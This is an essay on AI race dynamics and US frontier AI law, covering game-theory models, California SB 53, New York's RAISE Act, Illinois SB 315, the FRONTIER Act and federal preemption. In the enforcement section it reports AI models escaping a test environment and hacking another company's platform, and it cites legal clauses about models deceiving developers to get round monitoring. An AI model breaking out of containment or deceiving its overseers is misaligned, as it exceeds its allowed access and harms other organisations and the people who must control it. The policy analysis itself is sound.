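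| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

These percentages depend on the assumptions and don't show how large the real danger is, but the pattern is informative. More teams make the race more dangerous in every row, and less enmity makes it safer or leaves the risk at zero. However, extra teams lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than corner-cutting. With capability ranging up to 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team is less likely to come first in a large field.

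Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they don't know how far along any team is, including their own. A team that knows a rival is just behind it has a strong reason to drop its precautions.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes the assumption that the best score always wins. It models a race between two countries in which luck plays a part, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how much a lead counts. A country whose score is half a point higher wins 62 percent of the time when decisiveness is 1 and more than 99 percent of the time when it is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety increases a country's chance of winning by more.

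Luck also changes the finding about information. If countries can see each other's capabilities, some will learn that they are far apart and relax, while others will learn that they are close and cut corners. The calming effect is stronger at low decisiveness, so openness is safer than each country knowing only its own capability, but at high decisiveness openness is more dangerous. The switch comes at a decisiveness of about 6 for the values that Emery-Xu, Park and Trager plot.

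Publishing capabilities may make a race less intense in its early years but more intense near the end. This is a problem for non-state governance, which relies on openness so that peers can notice violations. A developer could avoid part of the problem by disclosing its safety practices without disclosing the capabilities of its unreleased models. However, the two are hard to separate when the practice is a test for dangerous capabilities.

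The race is also more dangerous if carelessness by either side, not just the winner, can cause a disaster. Each side then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so it invests less in caution. This is probably true of frontier AI, since several companies build and test powerful models at the same time and an accident at any of them could be disastrous.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager cite the missile race of the 1950s as evidence that fear of being behind leads to risk-taking. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States built missiles quickly, and when it learned in 1961 that the estimate was wrong, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. This is good evidence about the fear, but the danger came from the growth of the arsenals, whereas their model is about careless development.

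The models support the claim that rivals face strong temptations, but because neither includes a peer sanction, they cannot show whether the threat of losing staff or customers would outweigh those temptations.

### Few developers are easier to watch

Only a handful of companies can train the most capable models, which should make violations easier to notice. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that when few countries could have committed a violation, others can more easily detect it and identify the violator. In the $10 billion example, raising the chance of detection from one in four to three in four would lower the necessary sanction from $40 billion to about $13 billion. Losing a few very large customers might cost a frontier developer that much.

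But outsiders mostly see what a company releases, and the dangerous step may come earlier. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that want only profit and can speed up or slow down at any time. Mutual restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide new capabilities until it deploys them. The longer it can hide them, the harder restraint becomes, because a firm that speeds up can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favor transparency about internal capabilities. The one-shot race models give a mixed answer on transparency, and the results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they learn. Their setting seems closer to the AI industry, where companies adjust their plans all the time, although the last months of a race might be more like the one-shot models.

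### Developers fear the catastrophe too

An important objection is that the argument may use the wrong game, because a developer that causes a catastrophe suffers from it along with everyone else. Suppose this danger cuts the payoff for racing alone in the repeated game above from 5 to 2, while the payoff for mutual restraint stays at 3. A developer whose rival holds back then does better by holding back too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but are tempted to chase hares if they doubt one another.

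| Payoff to one developer | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 5 | 2 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

Researchers disagree about which game-theory model fits AI development. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as a Prisoner's Dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the Prisoner's Dilemma even for the race itself. It argues that racing is not in a party's own interest, because people overestimate the rewards of winning and because racing makes opponents more likely to race.

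Non-state governance is much more promising in a stag hunt, because developers need reassurance more than punishment. With the payoffs in the table, a developer should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 50 percent likely to do the same. Scientific dialogues and industry forums can build this confidence, but it becomes fragile as the number of rivals grows. If there are five developers and a single racer spoils the outcome for the rest, each developer needs to be about 84 percent sure that each of the other four will hold back, because 0.84 to the fourth power is about 0.5.

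Fear of disaster does not always turn the race into a stag hunt, either. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model all want to avoid a disaster, but they still skimp on safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which a careless player earns more in every round, whatever the rival does. Over a whole race, two careful players can each expect 59 points, while two careless ones can each expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of avoiding ruin. Once the risk of ruin exceeds about 13 percent, the careless pair does worse overall, even though carelessness still earns more in each round.

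Fudenberg and Koh give the most useful account of when fear is enough to make competing firms hold back. In their model, safety research advances at a steady pace, and both firms risk losing all future profits whenever the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety research. They look for equilibria, patterns of behavior that neither firm can gain by abandoning alone, and consider only strategies that depend on the current positions of the two firms and of safety research. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting mutual restraint is not. When the risk is high, the firms can sustain restraint, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, and universal racing is no longer an equilibrium. In between, both are possible. This middle range resembles a stag hunt, and a respected professional body could do the most good there by persuading each firm that the other will hold back. Patience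 and faster safety research also favor pacing.

Two equally advanced firms that start level with safety research do better if both pace than if both race only when the yearly risk of disaster from racing is at least as large as the extra profit growth it brings. In another invented case, profits grow 10 percent a year at full speed, and safety research advances half as fast as the firms can. Pacing then brings 5 percent growth, so the firms would prefer it only if racing carried a risk of at least 5 percent a year. At a constant risk of 4 percent a year, both would rather race, although that adds up to about a one-in-three chance of disaster within ten years.

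Society would want them to stop long before that. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about harm to others. Real executives presumably do care, at least about their own families, but firms that hold back out of self-interest can still do so much too late for everyone else.

Public statements are weak evidence of which game the companies are in. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and the leaders of several rivals soon voiced support. A company in a stag hunt would welcome that proposal, but so would a company in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because it would like all the others to slow down. The companies' actions when restraint required a sacrifice are better evidence.

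### Staff and customers can impose real costs

Peer sanctions can hurt even people who don't care about esteem. Emery-Xu and colleagues call these sanctions weak, but they mostly have social and professional disapproval in mind. A lost contract hurts a developer whether or not it values the customer's opinion. A researcher who resigns takes away some of the capability the company needs to win, which punishes the conduct and also makes it less tempting. Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves list the movement of top AI talent among the possible chokepoints in AI development.

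Punishing someone also hurts the person who does it. A bank that stops using the best model may fall behind other banks, while everyone benefits from a safer industry. An engineer who resigns may give up stock worth millions and be replaced by someone less worried. Each would prefer that others did the punishing, so organizing a boycott or walkout is itself a Prisoner's Dilemma. This is easiest to overcome when a few large customers act together, or when staff can refuse as a group, as Google's employees did over the Pentagon project. Customers have the most to lose by leaving if the misconduct has already produced a much better product, so the dilemma is hardest to overcome in that case.

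### National governments face the same temptation

A national government can change the incentives of companies under its control. It can inspect them, fine them and close them down, and a company that expects its rivals to face the same treatment loses much less by being careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that firms are exposed to the law in a way that countries are not. Even governments that lag in AI can impose billion-dollar fines on a multinational such as Google.

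But countries also want profit and power, and no government stands above them. A national government may neglect safety, or let its companies do so, if that would win a military lead. A treaty that relies on reputation and retaliation has the same weakness as a pact among companies. Emery-Xu and colleagues make their point about a decisive deviation with countries in mind. So the argument alone does not justify moving AI governance to a higher level. Its defenders must also show that the higher level can detect violations sooner, punish them more severely or make defection less rewarding.

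Changing the rewards may be the most practical of the three. *The IAEA Solution* analyzes a bargain in which the lagging country agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes enforce itself, because both sides are better off keeping it. Companies could in principle make similar trades, for example by giving a lagging developer access to safety research or a share of the leader's profits. A developer that would otherwise gamble on catching up would then risk losing those benefits.

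## What US state laws on frontier AI can and cannot do

A US state can fine a developer and take it to court even if the developer's rivals, customers and staff see nothing wrong with what it did. Three states have passed laws that apply this power to frontier AI. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026.

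### The case for state law

A few states can easily regulate most of the leading American developers. The OpenAI Foundation has its main place of business in San Francisco and is incorporated in Delaware, according to a consumer-protection suit against OpenAI by the Florida Attorney General's Office. Anthropic, Google and Meta also have their headquarters in California. A developer would gain little by moving, because it would still want customers in the largest states, and the RAISE Act covers any model that operates even partly in New York.

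A company's location can also give a state leverage under older laws. In September 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware were reviewing OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company. After the deaths of several young people who had used ChatGPT, they told its board that its charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that they would enforce this, according to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025). A company has good reason to listen to officials who are reviewing its restructuring. However, few developers began as charities, and restructurings are infrequent.

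Legislatures in these states also acted while Congress did not. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". Pritzker told the Daily Herald and other reporters that many in Washington were "captive to special interests". At the December 2026 debate that Keith covered, Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within twelve months, and Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center did not expect one to be signed in that time. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his Utah bill, which would require published safety protocols, incident reports and protection for employees who disclose problems.

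A rule in one large state can become national practice. New York replaced much of the RAISE Act's text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), and Illinois then used the same definitions. A developer can write one safety framework for all three states, and customers elsewhere can read it too. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sees an emerging "de facto national standard" for developer transparency. OpenAI calls this route to a national standard "reverse federalism".

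### What the three laws require

The three statutes share most of their wording. They are California's SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the amended RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three set the same casualty and damage thresholds for a catastrophe as the House of Representatives' bill, and all three cover anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a short report with each new model and report critical safety incidents, and they must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

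Most of the other duties fall only on "large" developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including how the developer recognizes dangerous capabilities, when it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters a thief would need to copy a model). Large developers must also regularly send the state summaries of any risk assessments for models they use internally.

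| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | Already in force | In force January 1, 2027 | Registration from January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| **Who is covered** | Developers above 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds, for models with some link to New York | Same thresholds |
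| **Safety framework** | Large developers publish it, follow it and review it yearly | Same, but it must describe their practices "in detail" | Same as California |
| **Deadline for incident reports** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent** | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| **Whistleblowers** | Protection for staff who handle critical risks; anonymous internal channel; right to sue over retaliation | No provisions | Same protection and channel, but the act creates no right to sue |
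| **Independent audit** | None | None | Every year |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| **Who sues for the fine** | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| **Who receives incident reports** | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |

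Illinois's audits are the biggest addition. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents and must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, including its own safety framework. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report with redactions. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Fiefia told the December panel that Utah lawmakers were worried about this conflict of interest, and Schruers wanted lawmakers to define what an AI audit measures before requiring one. Illinois's audits measure compliance, so a developer that faithfully follows a poor safety framework could pass.

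California has the best protection for whistleblowers. Its SB 53 already requires anonymous internal reporting with monthly updates, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as an improvement made by Illinois. SB 53 also lets protected employees sue over retaliation and recover attorney's fees, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes. If an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to a dismissal, for example, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The protection covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, so other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

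New York has the most promising regulator, a new office funded by developers. It can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements without new legislation. California's Department of Technology will recommend updated definitions each year, but the legislature has to adopt them.

All three laws have a gap that has received little attention. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue must report critical incidents if it trains a frontier model, but the main fines apply only to large developers. A well-funded start-up with a very capable model and few customers could therefore fail to report incidents without risking those fines.

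### The stronger rules that legislators dropped

In 2024 California's legislature passed a tougher bill, SB 1047, which would have required safety testing of some models before release. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, it would also have required a "kill switch" to shut a model down and incident reports within 72 hours. OpenAI and other large technology companies opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it. He then convened a group of experts, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), and their work led to SB 53, which focuses on disclosure.

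SB 53 became weaker before it passed. An earlier version analyzed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but the final law dropped this requirement. According to a California Legislature analysis, late amendments also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

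New York's original bill would have banned developers from releasing a model that they judged to pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", according to MultiState. Critical harm meant at least 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The ban relied on the developer's own judgment, but it would have given the attorney general grounds to sue over a reckless release. The final text omits the ban. The spread of California's wording to other states therefore made state rules more uniform but weakened New York's.

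These were political choices, so a later legislature could reverse them. Illinois has already adopted the audits that California dropped. The mildness of SB 53 reflects one year's compromise and does not prove that states cannot regulate frontier AI.

### The enforcement record

No fine, settlement or lawsuit under SB 53 appears to have become public by the end of August 2026. The best-known complaint came in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's safety framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project said the new model had reached that risk level and that OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place.

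OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were needed only when a model combined high cyber risk with a capacity for long-range autonomous work, but it admitted that its wording was "ambiguous". California's attorney general's office told Fortune only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

The dispute shows a weakness in making developers follow their own rules. The law gives companies a reason to write vague promises, because it is easier to defend themselves against a claim that they broke one. They can also change their promises. A developer has 30 days after a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification, so it could amend a rule that blocked a release and release the model before publishing either. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, complained that SB 53 required little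 more than "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and honesty about it.

The public also cannot yet tell how many incidents developers have reported. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymized totals, starting in 2027. New York's first such summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

The incidents of summer 2026 were a harder test. In July two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar breakouts. None of this triggered SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites reporting by Politico. OpenAI disclosed its own incident voluntarily. SB 53 requires a report only in these cases:

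- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, leads to death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A model can therefore break out of its developer's systems and into another company's without anyone having to tell the state, so long as nobody is hurt and the damage is moderate. The clause on deception comes closest to covering the July events, and a lawyer could argue that it applied. New York's 72-hour deadline would have made no difference, because New York and Illinois copied the same four cases. A law meant to give early warning should require reports of near misses, but these laws mostly require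 reports only after someone is injured.

In August OpenAI asked California to close part of this gap by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. The request came in the last days of the legislative session, and Politico reported that it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time.

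The request may also have been self-serving. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, the head of a company that sells AI control systems, as saying that the extra costs could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller rivals. OpenAI had made much the same argument against state rules a year earlier. Kimura added that the protections might still be necessary, and the July breakouts suggest he is right. Legislators could reduce OpenAI's advantage by keeping the revenue threshold for the costliest duties, but this would exempt any small developer with a dangerous model from those duties.

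### How much a $1 million fine hurts

In September 2026 Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion. The figure is unconfirmed, but the comparison would look similar at half that amount. A year has 525,600 minutes, so

$70 billion ÷ 525,600 ≈ $133,000 per minute,

and

$1 million ÷ $133,000 ≈ 7.5 minutes.

California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, about seven and a half minutes of OpenAI's revenue. New York and Illinois cap fines for repeat violations at $3 million, or about 23 minutes of revenue. The EU AI Act usually caps fines for general-purpose AI developers at 3 percent of annual turnover. For OpenAI that would be $2.1 billion, which is 11 days of revenue and 2,100 times California's maximum.

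The maximum fine also looks small next to what a developer could gain by breaking the rules. OpenAI's revenue of $70 billion a year is about $192 million a day. If skipping a promised safety test brought a release forward by a day and raised that day's revenue by 1 percent, the company would gain about $1.9 million. A $1 million fine would therefore not deter a company that cares only about money, even if it were certain to be caught.

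SB 53 does not say how to count violations, so an attorney general could try to count each day, or each skipped test, as a separate one, and a court would have to decide. A $1 million fine for every day of the year would come to $365 million, about half a percent of OpenAI's annual revenue. New York and Illinois do set a daily fine for large developers that fail to register, but it is $1,000, or $365,000 over a full year, which OpenAI takes in in less than three minutes.

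A state lawsuit over a violation of SB 53 could lead to a fine, but it would also bring bad publicity, take up executives' time and perhaps alarm large customers. The law therefore works partly by giving peer sanctions an official basis. These pressures may be enough to make a developer publish a document on time, but they are unlikely to make it give up a model that it expects to earn billions.

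### What a state cannot reach

The California, New York and Illinois laws give no official the power to stop a developer from training or releasing a dangerous model. New York and Illinois forbid large developers to operate without a registration statement, but the statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, and a developer with a dangerous model can still file one. An attorney general might ask a court for an emergency order under an older law, but would have to build the case from scratch while the danger grew.

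A shortage of technical staff also limits what states can do, though money could ease it. California's attorney general planned to hire an AI expert and some "investigative technologists", according to Hirst and Hossain's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. That is a sensible start, but a small team would struggle to check the claims of several companies that each employ many of the field's best researchers. New York's fees on developers are the better model because they let the budget grow with the work.

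The US Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts have long taken this to restrict state laws that discriminate against other states' businesses or burden them too heavily. But a state can sometimes ban the sale of products because of how they were made elsewhere. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, although nearly all the farms were outside the state. California could probably defend rules for models sold to Californians in a similar way. It would have a much weaker case for controlling how a Texas company trains a model that nobody in California uses.

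States have even less power in foreign affairs. They cannot make treaties, and courts can strike down a state law merely because it interferes with the president's diplomacy. In 2003 the Supreme Court struck down a California law for this reason. The law required insurers to disclose policies sold in Europe before and during the Second World War, so a state law can be struck down even if it is presented as a transparency measure.

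The federal government also controls exports. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has its headquarters in California, but the US Commerce Department decides whether the company may sell its most advanced chips to China. By May 2026 the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. California had no say in these approvals, even though the sales could help create frontier developers that it cannot inspect.

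States have no right to classified intelligence either. If a spy agency learns that a foreign government has stolen an American model, it need not tell the California Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 lets state officials pass incident reports to the federal government, but it cannot require the federal government to share information in return. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. Together with the exclusion of harm from lawful federal activity, this leaves much of the military use of AI outside state control.

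### What disclosure can lead to

Defenders of these laws reply that disclosure was never meant to be enough on its own. Brookings describes California's approach as starting with structured transparency and building the evidence needed for later regulation. This is a reasonable answer to the Collingridge dilemma, because a legislature that does not yet know which safeguards work can at least require developers to document theirs.

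The documents could matter in lawsuits. An injured person can use a developer's published safety practices to show what the company itself thought prudent, and a false statement about those practices is itself a violation. Older law can reinforce this. None of the three statutes described here is Florida's, but the state's attorney general is suing OpenAI under a general law on deceptive and unfair trade practices, and the complaint draws on the company's public statements.

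Insurers could use the same information, since they need some way to judge which developers are bad risks. Illinois's audit reports should help them do so, because the reports must describe any material departure from the law's requirements. If premiums rose for careless developers, the added cost could be many times the fine.

Both mechanisms are weaker when the possible harm is catastrophic. A developer cannot pay more in damages than it and its insurers own, so the threat of a lawsuit does less to deter it from risking harm beyond that amount. Confidentiality is also a problem, because plaintiffs and insurers can read the safety frameworks but cannot use public records laws to get the incident reports, from which they could learn much more about how the frameworks perform. Regulators have some reason to keep the reports secret, since a detailed account of a security failure can help the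 next attacker, but they could publish an account of each incident after the developer has fixed the fault.

The argument that disclosure prepares the way for stronger law has the best evidence so far. Illinois added audits within a year of SB 53, and the July breakouts led a company that had resisted California's law to ask for a tougher one. However, OpenAI's disclosure was voluntary, so the second example is better evidence for publicity than for SB 53. Only a successful attack on another company prompted the request. Learning from incidents in this way works only while they remain small enough to recover from.

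## Whether national law should replace state rules or build on them

If legislators want to learn from small incidents, someone has to be able to stop a dangerous model in the meantime. None of the three state laws gives an official that power, and states lack several other powers that a national government has or could take. The table shows what US law provides now and what the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would add.

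| Power | US law in December 2026 | What the FRONTIER Act would add |
|---|---|---|
| **Compulsory access to company systems** | Agencies can demand records in an investigation, but federal testing of frontier models is voluntary | Auditors with access to records, staff and systems |
| **Classified threat information** | The government may share it with companies | Nothing |
| **Protection against foreign theft** | Theft of trade secrets is a crime, but no federal statute sets a security standard for model weights | Security measures in every large developer's safety framework; reports of any unauthorized access to weights |
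| **Export control** | Yes | Nothing |
| **Authority to halt a model** | No dedicated power | Emergency orders |

States could supply some of this. Illinois will compel access through auditors, and a state could in principle ban a release within its borders. But no state can control exports, run a spy agency, or halt a model nationwide.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind work with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation voluntarily, according to Broadband Breakfast. Mitchell's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* reports that shortly before June 4, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asks some companies to give the government 30 days to review frontier models before release. Such requests work best with developers that are already careful.

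The federal Cybersecurity Act of 2015 also helps companies share information about vulnerabilities and incidents by protecting them from some liability and antitrust claims. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have renewed the act, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, have proposed an amendment to the annual defense bill on collaboration against adversaries and AI security risks, according to GovInfo, the government's document service.

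### How the government halted a model without an AI law

The federal government has already stopped frontier models once, using export controls. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received an order to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for every customer to ensure compliance. It did so worldwide by midnight, according to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

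The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security considered the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely basis. Under that act, the Commerce Department can privately notify a company by letter that it needs a license for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Lawfare explains that such a letter takes effect immediately, without a public comment period.

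Lawyers doubted that the law covered the case. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) noted that the department had consistently held that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review considered whether the department could have targeted the models' answers instead, since a developer clearly releases those to users, but the letter named the models themselves. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

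The department soon relaxed the order. It first exempted a list of named organizations and Anthropic's foreign staff (Tech Policy Press, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then announced that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Republic World, *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*). Access began to return on July 1 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

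The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as chips with serial numbers. This objection is strong for a model whose weights anyone can download, but weaker for one that runs on its developer's own servers, since Anthropic switched off such a model in less than seven hours. A bigger problem is that the government can use this power only when foreigners are involved, so a developer with only American staff and customers could have kept a dangerous model running. The government also had no deadline for justifying its order to a careful developer.

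### The proposed emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would replace this improvisation with an explicit power. Under the House text, the secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that poses a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. The secretary could issue a provisional order before completing a technical assessment, and without warning if the danger left no time for it. The order would last at most 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, at which the secretary would have to show adequate evidence.

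A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. It would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by renaming or copying the model. Violators could be fined up to $10 million a day, about 5 percent of what OpenAI takes in daily at its reported revenue. People who willfully broke an order could also go to prison for up to ten years, which is a more serious threat to an executive than any fine in the state laws.

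The main weakness is that these orders depend on one political appointee. A licensed auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary only has to consider acting. The bill would also make the orders the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of such a risk. That would protect developers from another letter like the one in June. But if the secretary were unwilling to act, the president would have to persuade or replace the secretary before anyone could halt the model. Dangers that build up slowly, such as a race to the bottom, would probably never count as imminent.

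The bill would also improve on state law in less dramatic ways. Federal officials would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which developers can now write however they like. The largest developers would need auditors to judge both whether their safeguards are adequate and whether they follow them. All frontier developers would have to report a loss of control or unauthorized access to weights within 72 hours, even if no one was hurt. The federal bill would therefore probably have required developers to report the July 2026 breakouts, which SB 53 did not.

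Congress could create all these powers without preempting any state law, because a state audit does not stop the secretary from issuing an emergency order.

### One rulebook, state laboratories or a federal floor

The White House wants Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and to set a single national standard. Its officials argue that state rules should not hinder American dominance in AI. The framework that the administration published on March 20, 2026, described in Lennett's (2026) *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, would leave states their general laws on child and consumer protection, their zoning rules and control over their own use of AI. The administration also opposes a new federal body to regulate AI broadly and prefers existing regulators and industry standards. The plan is weak protection against a catastrophe because it could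 remove state safety rules without putting a federal regulator in their place.

CCIA, Schruers's trade group, argues for a single national set of AI rules mainly on grounds of cost. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, says state lawmakers introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. He estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI, Broadband Breakfast reports. The estimate relies on CCIA's own assumptions, so it is better evidence of the industry's hopes than of the actual savings.

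Schruers gave a better example at the December debate that Keith covered. Some state laws require companies to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal data they would need to do it. He also argued that inconsistent rules hurt small businesses most and may drive some services out of a state. Both arguments are somewhat persuasive for AI products in general, but much less so for frontier safety laws, because California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same definitions and most of the duties fall on only a few very large companies.

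Fiefia would leave cross-border catastrophic risks to the federal government, but wants states to keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. But his own Utah bill, HB 286, would have had the state regulate frontier developers much as SB 53 does. A House committee approved it without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

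Fiefia says that states act because Congress has not. That makes sense if state rules on catastrophic risk are a temporary substitute for federal ones. It also implies that he should be willing to give up the state rules once a good federal law exists, which is close to what some supporters of preemption want. He and those supporters differ mostly over whether the federal protection or the end of the state rules should come first.

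The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), Butler's organization, wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them. Butler told the panel that ordinary legal doctrine could then settle direct conflicts between state and federal rules. Public Citizen, a consumer group, has also called for national protections "as a regulatory floor", according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). Trahan now also supports a floor, although both the June draft and the bill she introduced in July would have displaced some stricter state rules.

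For catastrophic risk, the strongest case is for a federal floor, a minimum standard that states can exceed. It lets state officials act if a federal administration neglects its duties, and the extra cost is small for companies that spend billions on AI. The case would be weaker if states began to demand incompatible safeguards, but so far they have mostly copied one another.

### Attempts to preempt by executive action

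Federal law overrides state law when the two conflict, and Congress can also expressly bar states from regulating a subject. In 2025 Republicans included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it. In November, Republican leaders considered adding a ban on such laws to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes.

Trump then turned to executive action. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which has three main parts:

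- the attorney general must form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court;
- the Commerce Department must list state laws it considers "onerous";
- states with such laws lose access to some of the money in a $42.5 billion federal broadband program.

The order does not itself cancel any state law. Butler wrote within days that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The federal government can still sue states or withhold money from them, and a state that depends on the money may give in before a judge decides whether the funding condition is lawful.

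On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement that offers another theory. Under that theory, a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with ...", meaning federal law could displace it without Congress having said so. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. An agency uses a policy statement to tell companies how it reads the law, so a court would still have to accept the theory before it could invalidate a state law.

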